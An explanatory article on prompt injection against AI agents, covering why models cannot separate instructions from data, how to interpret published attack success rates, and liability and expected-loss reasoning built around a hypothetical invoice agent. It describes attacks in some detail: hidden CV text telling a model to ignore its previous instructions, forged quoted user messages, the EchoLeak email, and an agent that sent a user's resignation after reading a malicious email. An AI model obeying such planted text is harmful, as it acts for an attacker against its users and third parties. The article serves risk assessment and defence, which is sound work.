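# Liability and Procurement Rules for AI Agents Known to Be Vulnerable to Prompt Injection

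## What prompt injection is and who stands to lose from it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker writes instructions that the model follows as though its user had given them. In the indirect form, the attacker places these instructions in an email, web page or document that the model reads during ordinary work, without using the software directly. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Four years later, a researcher from OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software weaknesses, still called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

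The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public body that advises British organisations on computer security, gave a harmless example in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of its technical directors, described a recruiter who asks a language model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has added hidden text to the CV, instructing the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A human reader would not notice the text, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV, and the candidate may well get the interview.

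Nobody loses much in that story, because the model only gives a score. An agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or making payments, so the same trick can cost real money. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's own testing of its browser agent. A user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the user's inbox, followed the instructions in it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says a successful attack could also make an agent send money. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at AI agents.

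### Why the model cannot tell the difference

An agent's developer writes instructions for it, the user adds a request, and the software fetches any outside material the task needs. All of this goes into the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes which token is likely to come next, given everything before it, and repeats this step until it has produced an answer or a command to a tool. It does not enforce a boundary between instructions it should follow and material it should only read. Developers can label the outside material ("the following is a CV"), which helps, but the labels are also text in the sequence, and an attacker can write them too.

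David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, though most security engineers find the comparison natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly built website inserts a visitor's form entries directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL in place of a surname can make the database run it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database the complete structure of the command before supplying the visitor's input. The database then cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains, so the fix does not depend on anyone recognising malicious input.

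It works because a database executes instructions and stores data, so engineers can keep the two apart. A language model has no such distinction for them to enforce. David C describes detection filters, training the model to prioritize its real instructions, and marking outside text as data as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.

He therefore proposes comparing prompt injection instead to a "confused deputy", the established name for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises risk owners to treat injection as a residual risk, one that remains after all safeguards are in place and that no product will remove. Designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call,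 and should rely mainly on deterministic safeguards, which are controls outside the model that work regardless of what it outputs. Buyers should be wary of anyone who claims to "stop" the attack. Where that leftover risk is more than a system can bear, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

David C also argues from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites used databases but few had protected themselves. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures and LinkedIn among the organisations that suffered breaches. He fears a similar wave from agents that companies deploy first and secure later.

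### How firm is "never"?

The NCSC post is careful in its wording: there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof of something stronger. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the same word gives the same numbers whether it stands in the developer's instructions or in a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal detector looks at the model's internal numbers and guesses whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. Its error rate is then

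½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources lie: 0 if they look identical, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the detector still errs 1% of the time. Only complete separation brings the error to zero, and a shared vocabulary rules that out at the input. For the model's deeper layers, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it.

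The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfection, but it gives no attack success rate, and a model could fall short of perfection by very little. It also covers only designs that process trusted and untrusted text together and let the result decide which tools to use. Pant and colleagues list the designs it does not cover: separate encoders for the two kinds of text, hard limits on which text can influence which computation, and an external program that authorises every tool call. Such a program can be added to a present-day model, so "never" applies to the model itself and not necessarily to the whole deployed agent.

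A more serious objection is that defining prompt injection as instructions hidden in data is too narrow. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an emailed request for a travel refund which states that the department head has approved it. The email makes a factual claim rather than giving a hidden command, and the right response depends on whether that claim is true. If an agent accepts all such claims, it will pay fraudsters, but ignoring them all would mean rejecting genuine approvals.

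Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider two situations that look identical to the agent, one honest and one forged. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly grants the forged one with probability *p*, so the two error probabilities always add up to one. Better training cannot change that sum, but a check that tells the two situations apart can lower it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that their theorem does not establish that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify.

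Their experiments suggest that the problem is practical. They built an email assistant, gave it a tool for sending messages, and had its user authorise only reading. Another model, which could see the assistant's standing instructions, wrote emails meant to make it send something anyway and revised them after each failure, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. Two widely available injection detectors did about as well as chance at telling emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones. An open model that its developers had trained to resist injection sent unauthorised replies to such emails 88.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on. The assistant could not check who had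 written what, so these figures describe agents without verification, of which there may be many.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) takes a compatible view from an engineering perspective. Even perfectly separating instructions from data would probably not be enough, because an agent could still take the right action with false details, such as the wrong bank account number.

Developers do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. By March 2026, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, the company was treating the most effective attacks as social engineering and recommended limiting the damage from those that succeed. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune.

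In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that this result holds only with added safeguards switched on. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), said more cautiously that the model is "very hard to prompt inject successfully". In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better, which seems about right. A falling success rate does not determine how much anyone stands to lose, because, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes, the possible damage grows with every new kind of access even as failure becomes less likely.

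### The accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads a shared inbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order, updates supplier records and queues payments, which a clerk releases in batches. An email arrives that appears to come from a regular supplier. It may contain hidden text directing the agent to replace the supplier's bank details, or it may state that the supplier has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the change. The agent enters the new bank details in the supplier's record. A week later, the clerk releases a batch that includes €40,000 for a genuine invoice, and the money goes to the attacker. The supplier has delivered the goods and still expects payment.

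Six parties have a part in this loss.

| Party | In this case | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Makes the language model | How the model performs in injection tests | Training, safeguards offered with the model, what it publishes |
| Agent vendor | Builds and sells the invoice agent | Which tools the agent has and how they connect | Design, default settings, updates |
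| Deployer | The manufacturer | Its suppliers, payment sizes and internal checks | The agent's permissions, approval rules, whether to use the agent at all |
| User | The clerk | The task at hand and what a normal bill looks like | The wording of requests, the release of payments |
| Injured third party | The supplier | Perhaps not even that an agent reads its emails | Nothing inside the system |
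| Attacker | The sender of the forged email | Usually little about the set-up | The text, and how often to try |

One firm can hold several of these roles. A model provider that sells a finished agent is also the vendor, and a manufacturer that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer. The European Union's AI Act also assigns duties by role, but its "provider" of an AI system can be a different firm from the one that made the underlying model.

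As the table shows, the model provider has the best information about how often attacks succeed but almost none about what a successful attack would cost this manufacturer. The manufacturer is in the opposite position. The vendor decides, through its default settings, whether most customers will ever run the safeguards behind the provider's best figures.

Anthropic's July 2026 Opus 5 system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model) points out that real attackers typically do not know the deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. This offers some protection, but less for a product on general sale, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it. The system card also notes that a single text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker need not choose a victim.

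People already disagree about how much to expect of the clerk. OpenAI advises users to review confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad commands, such as telling an agent to take whatever action their email requires. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams behind such advice. It argues that people can learn to spot a scam, but a technical flaw is for the developer to fix, so equating the two shifts responsibility onto users. The supplier's position is simpler because it chose neither the agent nor its safeguards. The manufacturer and the vendor can divide losses between themselves by contract, but the law firm FKKS noted in a June 2026 overview of agent liability that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. They ordinarily would not bind a supplier who never signed them either.

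Developers measure how often prompt injection succeeds and publish the results, and nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely from models of the current design. What follows for those who sell, buy, insure or regulate these agents? In particular, does publishing a success rate protect the firm that published it, or does it count against everyone who could have read it and went ahead anyway?

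### Knowing of a weakness, a rate or an exploit

Liability depends on what exactly somebody knew. Every competent vendor knows that language models are open to prompt injection, a class of weakness with no identifying number and no patch. After the NCSC's post, a business buyer would also struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable. Even so, this general knowledge supports a duty to warn and to design with care. FKKS expects claims that vendors inadequately disclosed security risks and that deployers were careless in choosing, testing or monitoring an agent.

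A *rate* is more specific. Anthropic's system card reports that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on one benchmark. A buyer can use such a figure to compare products, and an insurer can begin to work out a price. But the figure describes one model, one set of attacks and one safeguard setting, and it can go out of date with the next release. In a dispute, the figure is evidence that the manufacturer that read it knew some attacks succeed, but the manufacturer can also use it to show that it picked a product with a low rate.

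An *exploit* is a particular attack that works on a particular product. In EchoLeak, a well-known case, a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files, according to course slides from UT Austin. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Delay is easy to prove with an exploit, because the vendor learned of it on a specific date and can usually do something about it. Exploits can also have success rates, which are easy to misread. OpenAI describes an email, reported to it by outside researchers, that worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time in testing with one user request. That figure measures how reliable one attack was, not the share of all attacks that succeeded.

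Ordinary contract language tends to blur these differences. Suppose the vendor promised the manufacturer that its agent had "no known vulnerabilities". If the whole class counts as a known vulnerability, the vendor broke that promise on the day of sale, as would any other vendor of such agents who made it. If only catalogued exploits count, the vendor may have kept its promise even though the model provider had published an attack success rate above zero. The manufacturer has lost €40,000 either way. If the forged email used an exploit that the vendor had left unpatched for three months, the manufacturer has a fairly conventional complaint about a late repair. If the email's wording was new, the parties would instead argue about whether anyone should have let the agent change bank details based on an email.

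## How to read a published injection success rate

A model's published injection success rate depends on the test and on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose the manufacturer had used Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, to compare models before buying its invoice agent. The card reports that a single injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 20.0%. That gap is wide enough that Opus 5 is probably harder to attack. In September, Anthropic reported a 15-attempt rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 on an enlarged version of the same test. It also reported a separate coding test in which 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded.

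These figures can all be correct, because the tests behind them differed. Six details explain most of the differences, and a rate is of little use without them. A reader can check them in this order: which attacks the testers used, how many attempts they allowed, which tools the agent had, which safeguards were on, who ran the test, and what counted as a success.

### Fixed attacks and attackers that learn

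The July ranking comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing systems. The security firm Gray Swan built it with government testing institutes in Britain and the United States and several model developers. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI agents. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The July benchmark builds on that contest and has 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models, spread over 28 scenarios. Each scenario combines an ordinary task with a harm the attacker wants to cause, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

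These attacks are static, meaning nobody rewrote them after seeing how Opus 5 or Sol responded. They are also unusually good, because skilled people wrote them and only the attacks that transferred well stayed in the set. The resulting rate therefore does not estimate the share of malicious emails in circulation that would fool an agent. Most criminals probably write worse attacks, though a patient one who can practise on the product may write better ones.

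A static set of attacks makes any system tuned to it look safer than it is. Once developers know the attacks, or others like them, they can train a model to ignore them or a filter to catch them. Even without meaning to, they will tend to release the version of a model that scores well. The score can then improve faster than the model's resistance to new attacks. Benchmarks of this kind quickly stop being useful. Anthropic stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring at or near the maximum, and OpenAI retired two of its own tests for the same reason.

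The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports results against both OpenAI's own attacks and outside ones. OpenAI trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. On the indirect version of that test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time. The first figure is per query and the second is per set of 15 attempts, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI tuned Astra to its own test. A buyer should still give more weight to the outside result. For jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden help from a model, a second attacker that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half of the static test prompts. OpenAI describes no such check for prompt injection.

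The bias can also make a model look worse. Participants in a contest tailor their attacks to the models in front of them, so those models tend to do worse on a benchmark made from the winning attacks. Anthropic noted in July that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason. By September it was leaving such models out.

Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *The attacker moves second* how much static tests can miss. They took 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They tuned attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and human testers, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Developers have since released several generations of models, so those percentages are out of date, but the finding changed how developers test.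 Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security", and it now reports results from an attacker that learns.

That attacker is Shade, a Gray Swan tool. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against new models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade is not fully adaptive, because it is not trained against the model under test. But it is trained on the exact tasks in the test, which a real attacker usually cannot practise on. In September Anthropic added results from a stronger version that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

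| Share of attempts that succeeded, without injection filters | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Shade attacker, July figures | 0.56% | not yet released |
| Earlier Shade attacker, September figures | 2.68% | 9.26% |
| Stronger Shade attacker, September figures | 90.93% | 56.87% |

The rise from 0.56% to 2.68% probably reflects a change in what Anthropic counted, since the September test included requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model. The jump to 90.93% came from using a stronger attacker. This also reversed the two models' ranking, so a buyer who relied on the earlier test would have picked the model that did worse on the later one. Anthropic calls the new test "highly permissive" and does not expect real attackers to do as well. That caution is fair, but the 0.56% may likewise understate the risk, because it depended as much on the weakness of one attacker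 as on the strength of the model.

### What repeated attempts add

A rate for one attempt and a rate for 15 attempts describe the same test, and it is tempting to calculate one from the other. If every attempt had the same probability *p* of success, and attempts were independent of each other, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, with *p* at 3.1% and *k* at 15, the formula gives 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Working backwards from 20.0% gives about 1.5% per attempt, about half the true rate of 3.1%.

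The formula fails because attempts are correlated. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, so successes cluster. After one attempt in a scenario succeeds, further successes there raise the single-attempt rate but not the 15-attempt rate, which only records whether any attempt worked. In the computer-use test in Anthropic's July results, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and all of these roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. In the browser test, 3.70% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off. With ten independent attempts at each scenario, that rate would have produced at least one success in about 40 of the 129 scenarios, but only 11 had one.

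Even readers who know that attempts are correlated cannot extrapolate from the two published figures, because different patterns of correlation can produce the same figures. The table below compares the independence formula with two invented patterns that both fit Sol's results. In pattern A, 22.5% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a success rate of 13.8% per attempt, and the rest are immune. In pattern B, 10% of scenarios have a success rate of 23.8% per attempt, and the other 90% have a rate of 0.8%.

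| Probability of at least one success | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 3.1% | 38% | 96% |
| Invented pattern A | 3.1% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Invented pattern B | 3.1% | 20% | 60% |

Two experts could cite the same published figures in court, one to claim that 100 attempts would succeed 22.5% of the time and the other to claim 60%. Neither could justify their number without results for each scenario.

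An older result shows that the formula can be roughly right for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan measured success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Real attackers' success is even harder to predict, because they can learn from failures, which a static benchmark does not allow.

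The same test can also produce two very different success rates, depending on whether they are calculated per attempt or per scenario. In the September coding test with the earlier attacker, 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 67.5%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 2.68% while a claimant's lawyer truthfully quoted 67.5%. The per-attempt rate better fits a company that receives one stray malicious email. The per-scenario rate better fits a company facing a persistent attacker, although few real attackers would get 200 tries before somebody noticed.

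An attack that works on one agent may well work on every agent with the same model and set-up, so an insurer that covers many companies with such agents cannot treat their risks as independent.

### The tools the agent uses

One model's results can vary more across types of task than different models' results vary on the same task. VentureBeat highlighted this in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the reported rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These last two figures are almost certainly the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, because they equal 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's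 later computer-use tests.

Newer models show the same pattern at much lower rates. Fable 5.1's overall rate on the enlarged Gray Swan benchmark was 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, where the agent sends structured commands to other software.

Which of these figures applies to the invoice agent depends on how it updates supplier records, which the manufacturer may never have asked about. If the agent sends commands to the accounting software, the tool-use figure is the closest match. If the software is too old for that and the agent has to click through its screens, the computer-use figure is closer. The 1.0% average doesn't describe either arrangement. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to sort their agents by type of environment and to treat any environment without a published rate as untested. Even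 the rate for a matching environment is only an approximation, because the benchmark's agents did not have this manufacturer's instructions, suppliers or permissions.

### Which safeguards were on

Anthropic's tests use two main safeguards outside the model. Injection probes inspect what tools return and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks actions it labels dangerous. In July's browser test, auto mode made more difference than the choice of model. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either. In the September coding test, which used the stronger attacker, the probes reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

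A buyer therefore needs to know which safeguards come with the product. Anthropic ran the browser tests in its own product, Claude Cowork, where the probes are always on. Its figures "without safeguards" describe a configuration that no Cowork customer can get. VentureBeat pointed out in the spring that a firm building its own agent through Anthropic's programming interface gets the model without the product's safeguards, and it recommended getting written confirmation of which number applies. The vendor of the invoice agent probably builds on such an interface. If so, it should not quote the zero from Cowork in its sales material unless it has added equivalent protection and tested it.

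In the newest figures, the named model may not be the one that answered. Anthropic's general-access models have classifiers that pass some requests touching on cybersecurity or biology to an older model, and the September tests include these fallbacks. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, the older Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1, so the published 9.26% is mostly a result for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack on those succeeded.

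Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the classifier left to it, and those may have contained easier attacks, so we can't conclude that the model is immune on its own. The combined rate is the relevant one for a customer who will get the same fallbacks. But how often fallbacks occur depends on the work. They affected about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the Gray Swan benchmark and under 10% of its computer-use and tool-use runs, so an invoice agent would presumably trigger them less often than a coding agent.

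### What a rate of zero means

The July result of zero successful attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode on, across 129 browser scenarios, has a margin of error. Suppose the scenarios are independent and the true probability of a successful attack in each is *p*. The probability of seeing no successes in 129 scenarios is then (1 − *p*)^129, which equals 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of this size would still find no successful attacks one time in 20.

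The result therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about 2.3%, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For the 110 scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in September, the bound is about 2.7%. Dividing by the 1,100 individual attempts, ten per scenario, would give 0.27%, which is too low because attempts at the same scenario tend to fail together. Claude Fable 5 had one successful attack in the same 110 scenarios, and chance could easily account for the difference.

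The bound only covers attacks like those in the test. Anthropic's staff curated the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of the attacks an agent will face in use. In July Anthropic called the browser test adaptive, but in September it explained that testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. Results from 129 old attacks can't put an upper limit on how often a new one would succeed. The zero does show that these attacks, some of which worked with the safeguards off, stopped working when auto mode was on.

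### Who ran the test and what they counted

Outside testing is preferable because a developer that writes, runs and reports its own test makes many small choices and has an interest in the result. OpenAI's GPT-Red tests and Anthropic's browser test are internal, while Gray Swan ran the September benchmark and supplied the attacker for the coding and computer-use tests. Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that runs of the newer Claude models labelled "without thinking", meaning without step-by-step reasoning before each answer, had used thinking. Anthropic's July figure for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking was 0.39%, and the September figure, with the correct setting, was 3.57%. The September test also added fallbacks, but the rate with thinking fell between July and September, so the correction probably explains most of the rise. A buyer who relied on the July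 figure had no way to spot the error.

The manufacturer should also check how each test defines a successful attack. Gray Swan's benchmark tests for irreversible harm, including leaked or destroyed data and unintended payments. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injected instruction took effect, and Anthropic adds that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. In the invoice case, the agent changed the bank details and the clerk released the money, so a test that counts only payments by the agent would record the attack as unsuccessful. The manufacturer should also ask whether the attacks included false statements or only commands.

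### Comparing developers

These problems are worse when figures come from different developers. In July Anthropic reported a 15-attempt rate of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, and in September OpenAI reported 27.0% for the same model and benchmark. The main known difference is the attack set, which had grown from 1,130 attacks to 1,810, though OpenAI may also have tested a later version of the model. In its September comparison, Anthropic named Gemini 3.7 Flash as the strongest model from another developer, at 9.2%, although OpenAI had reported 8.5% for Astra on an almost identical number of attacks. Because these two rates are so close and the attack sets do not quite match, the difference is not a good reason to buy one model rather than the other.

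Safeguards also differed. In Anthropic's July figures, the Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while other developers' models ran through their public services, which may have included some. Any bias from this would have favored the other models, so it cannot explain Claude's lead. OpenAI states that its 8.5% for Astra was measured with safeguards enabled.

Even the ranking of models can depend on who wrote the attacks. In August, OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests gave attack success rates of 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which made Luna the most robust by that measure. On Gray Swan's attacks in July, Luna was the least robust by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0%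 for Sol. A customer choosing Luna would want to know which attacks resemble the ones it expects, and neither set of results shows this.

Developers also differ in how much they publish. When VentureBeat compared their disclosures in the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave results for four types of environment, at several attempt counts and with safeguards on and off. It had also run a one-week bounty in which outsiders attacked the model live. OpenAI gave one robustness score for known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Google said Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no number. Meta had tested its separate protective software on a public benchmark, where the software cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75%, but had not published a rate for a model in a product. OpenAI has since added the Gray Swan results, which makes its disclosures much easier to compare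 with Anthropic's.

Scores that count the defender's successes can make large changes in the failure rate look small. OpenAI's connector score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5, which means the failure rate rose from about 0.2% to 3.7%, roughly eighteenfold. Converting every score to an attack success rate before comparing it avoids this problem.

A developer can disclose more results and still present them unclearly. Researchers quoted in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that Anthropic had quietly reported declines in safety, including weaker resistance to injection, beneath a reassuring headline. The browser results do show weaker resistance. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5, up from 5.9% against the earlier Mythos Preview. The critics could make this point only because Anthropic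 had published the numbers. A developer that publishes nothing avoids such criticism, and a buyer should not treat the absence of results as a good result.

Finally, published rates become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), about two months after the results for Fable 5.1. The older rate does not carry over to the newer model, and an upgrade may be less robust, as the drop in resistance from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 shows. Anyone who relies on a rate should record it with the model version, date and test settings.

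The table sets out how far a reader can go with a rate whose test conditions are known.

| Reasonable inference | Inference that goes too far |
|---|---|
| One model resisted a given set of attacks better than another under similar conditions | It will resist new attacks better, or by the same factor |
| An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 20.0% of cases in this test | The rate for 100 attempts follows from a formula |
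| No success in 129 scenarios puts the rate for similar scenarios below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence | The agent is immune |
| Safeguards stopped these attacks in the developer's own product | They protect an agent that another firm builds on the same model |
| A model did poorly when it controlled a computer through its screen | It will do equally poorly when it sends commands to software |
| Anyone who read the figure knew that some attacks succeed | They knew of the particular attack that caused a loss |
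| Attackers got through at this rate in the test | The deployer will suffer a breach at this rate, or can price one without knowing its own exposure |

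## Estimating the loss and deciding whether to deploy

The manufacturer can turn a published success rate into an expected loss by adding two numbers of its own:

expected yearly loss = *N* × *p* × *L*.

*N* is the number of injection attacks the agent encounters in a year, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds against this deployment, and *L* is the average loss per successful attack.

A benchmark helps estimate only *p*, and only roughly, because it tests a different agent on a selected set of attacks. *N* depends on how many strangers can put text where the agent will read it and what they could gain. *L* depends on the agent's permissions and on what happens after it acts. For this reason, Xu, Dai and colleagues argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) that nobody can price an agent's risk from the model alone. The same model can be harmless in a test environment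 and catastrophic in a regulated financial process.

### The invoice agent in numbers

We assume that the invoice agent meets 100 attacks a year, each a single attempt, and that each success costs $50,000, roughly the €40,000 payment plus cleanup costs. The manufacturer is choosing between two models with single-attempt attack success rates of 0.2% and 3.1%, the July benchmark figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The expected yearly loss is 100 × 0.002 × $50,000 = $10,000 with the stronger model and $155,000 with the weaker one.

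Suppose the accounting software refuses to pay more than $1,000 to a recently changed bank account until a second employee has phoned the supplier, using the number in the signed contract. If this check always works, a successful attack costs at most $1,000, and the expected loss falls to $200 with the stronger model and $3,100 with the weaker one. The weaker model with the approval step has a lower expected loss than the stronger model without it. The step reduces the loss by a factor of 50, while switching to the stronger model reduces it by a factor of 15.5.

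For the 15-attempt rates, 2.0% and 20.0%, *N* must count attackers and not emails.

| Assumed attacks in a year | Approval step | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single attempts | No | $10,000 | $155,000 |
| 100 single attempts | Yes | $200 | $3,100 |
| 100 attackers, 15 attempts each | No | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 100 attackers, 15 attempts each | Yes | $2,000 | $20,000 |

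The last two rows count one loss per attacker, which is reasonable if the manufacturer notices the first theft and blocks the sender. The 15-attempt rate applies to each attacker, so multiplying it by the number of emails would overstate the loss. If 100 emails came from attackers who sent 15 each, there would be fewer than seven attackers, and the expected loss with the stronger model would be about $6,700, not $100,000.

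The approval step also adds about $3,000 a year in staff time, assuming 200 phone calls at $15 each. Even so, the weaker model with the step costs less than the stronger model without it. A bigger worry is that the second employee may be fooled or may skip the call. If that happens in 10% of successful attacks, and the full $50,000 is then lost, the average loss per successful attack is $5,900. The weaker model's expected loss rises to $18,290, compared with $10,000 for the stronger model without any check. Leaving aside the cost of the calls, the stronger model becomes the cheaper option once the check fails in more than about 4.5% of successful attacks. No model benchmark measures that failure rate, but the manufacturer can measure it by sending its own staff forged requests.

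### The loss an average hides

The $10,000 figure is an average annual loss. If attacks succeed independently of each other, the manufacturer will lose nothing in about 82% of years with the stronger model and at least $50,000 in the others. Since successes tend to cluster, years with losses are probably rarer than this, and the losses in those years larger.

Some successful attacks may also cost far more than $50,000. Suppose that in one out of 100, the agent changes the bank details of many suppliers before a large payment run, and $2 million goes to the attacker. The average loss per successful attack rises to $69,500, and the stronger model's expected yearly loss rises from $10,000 to $13,900. The increase is modest, but the manufacturer has a 0.2% chance each year of losing $2 million with the stronger model, or about 3% with the weaker one. A company that could not survive such a loss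 has to consider it separately from the average.

A worst-case estimate assumes, as David C advises, that the attacker can use all of the agent's tools, and it leaves out the success rate. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can do before somebody has to make another independent decision. In the invoice case, the clerk's release of the batch is not a meaningfully independent decision, because the clerk sees only the bank details that the agent entered.

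If the $1,000 limit applies to each payment, an attacker who changes the account details of 400 suppliers could still collect $400,000. The software should therefore also limit the total paid to recently changed accounts in a day or a week.

Xu and colleagues measure the tail by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. They took 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents and simulated controls that intervened only when the loss avoided would exceed the cost of intervening. The controls reduced that average by 72%. The study used real runs but assigned the losses by documented rules, so the result depends on how realistic those rules are.

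### What is known about attacks and losses

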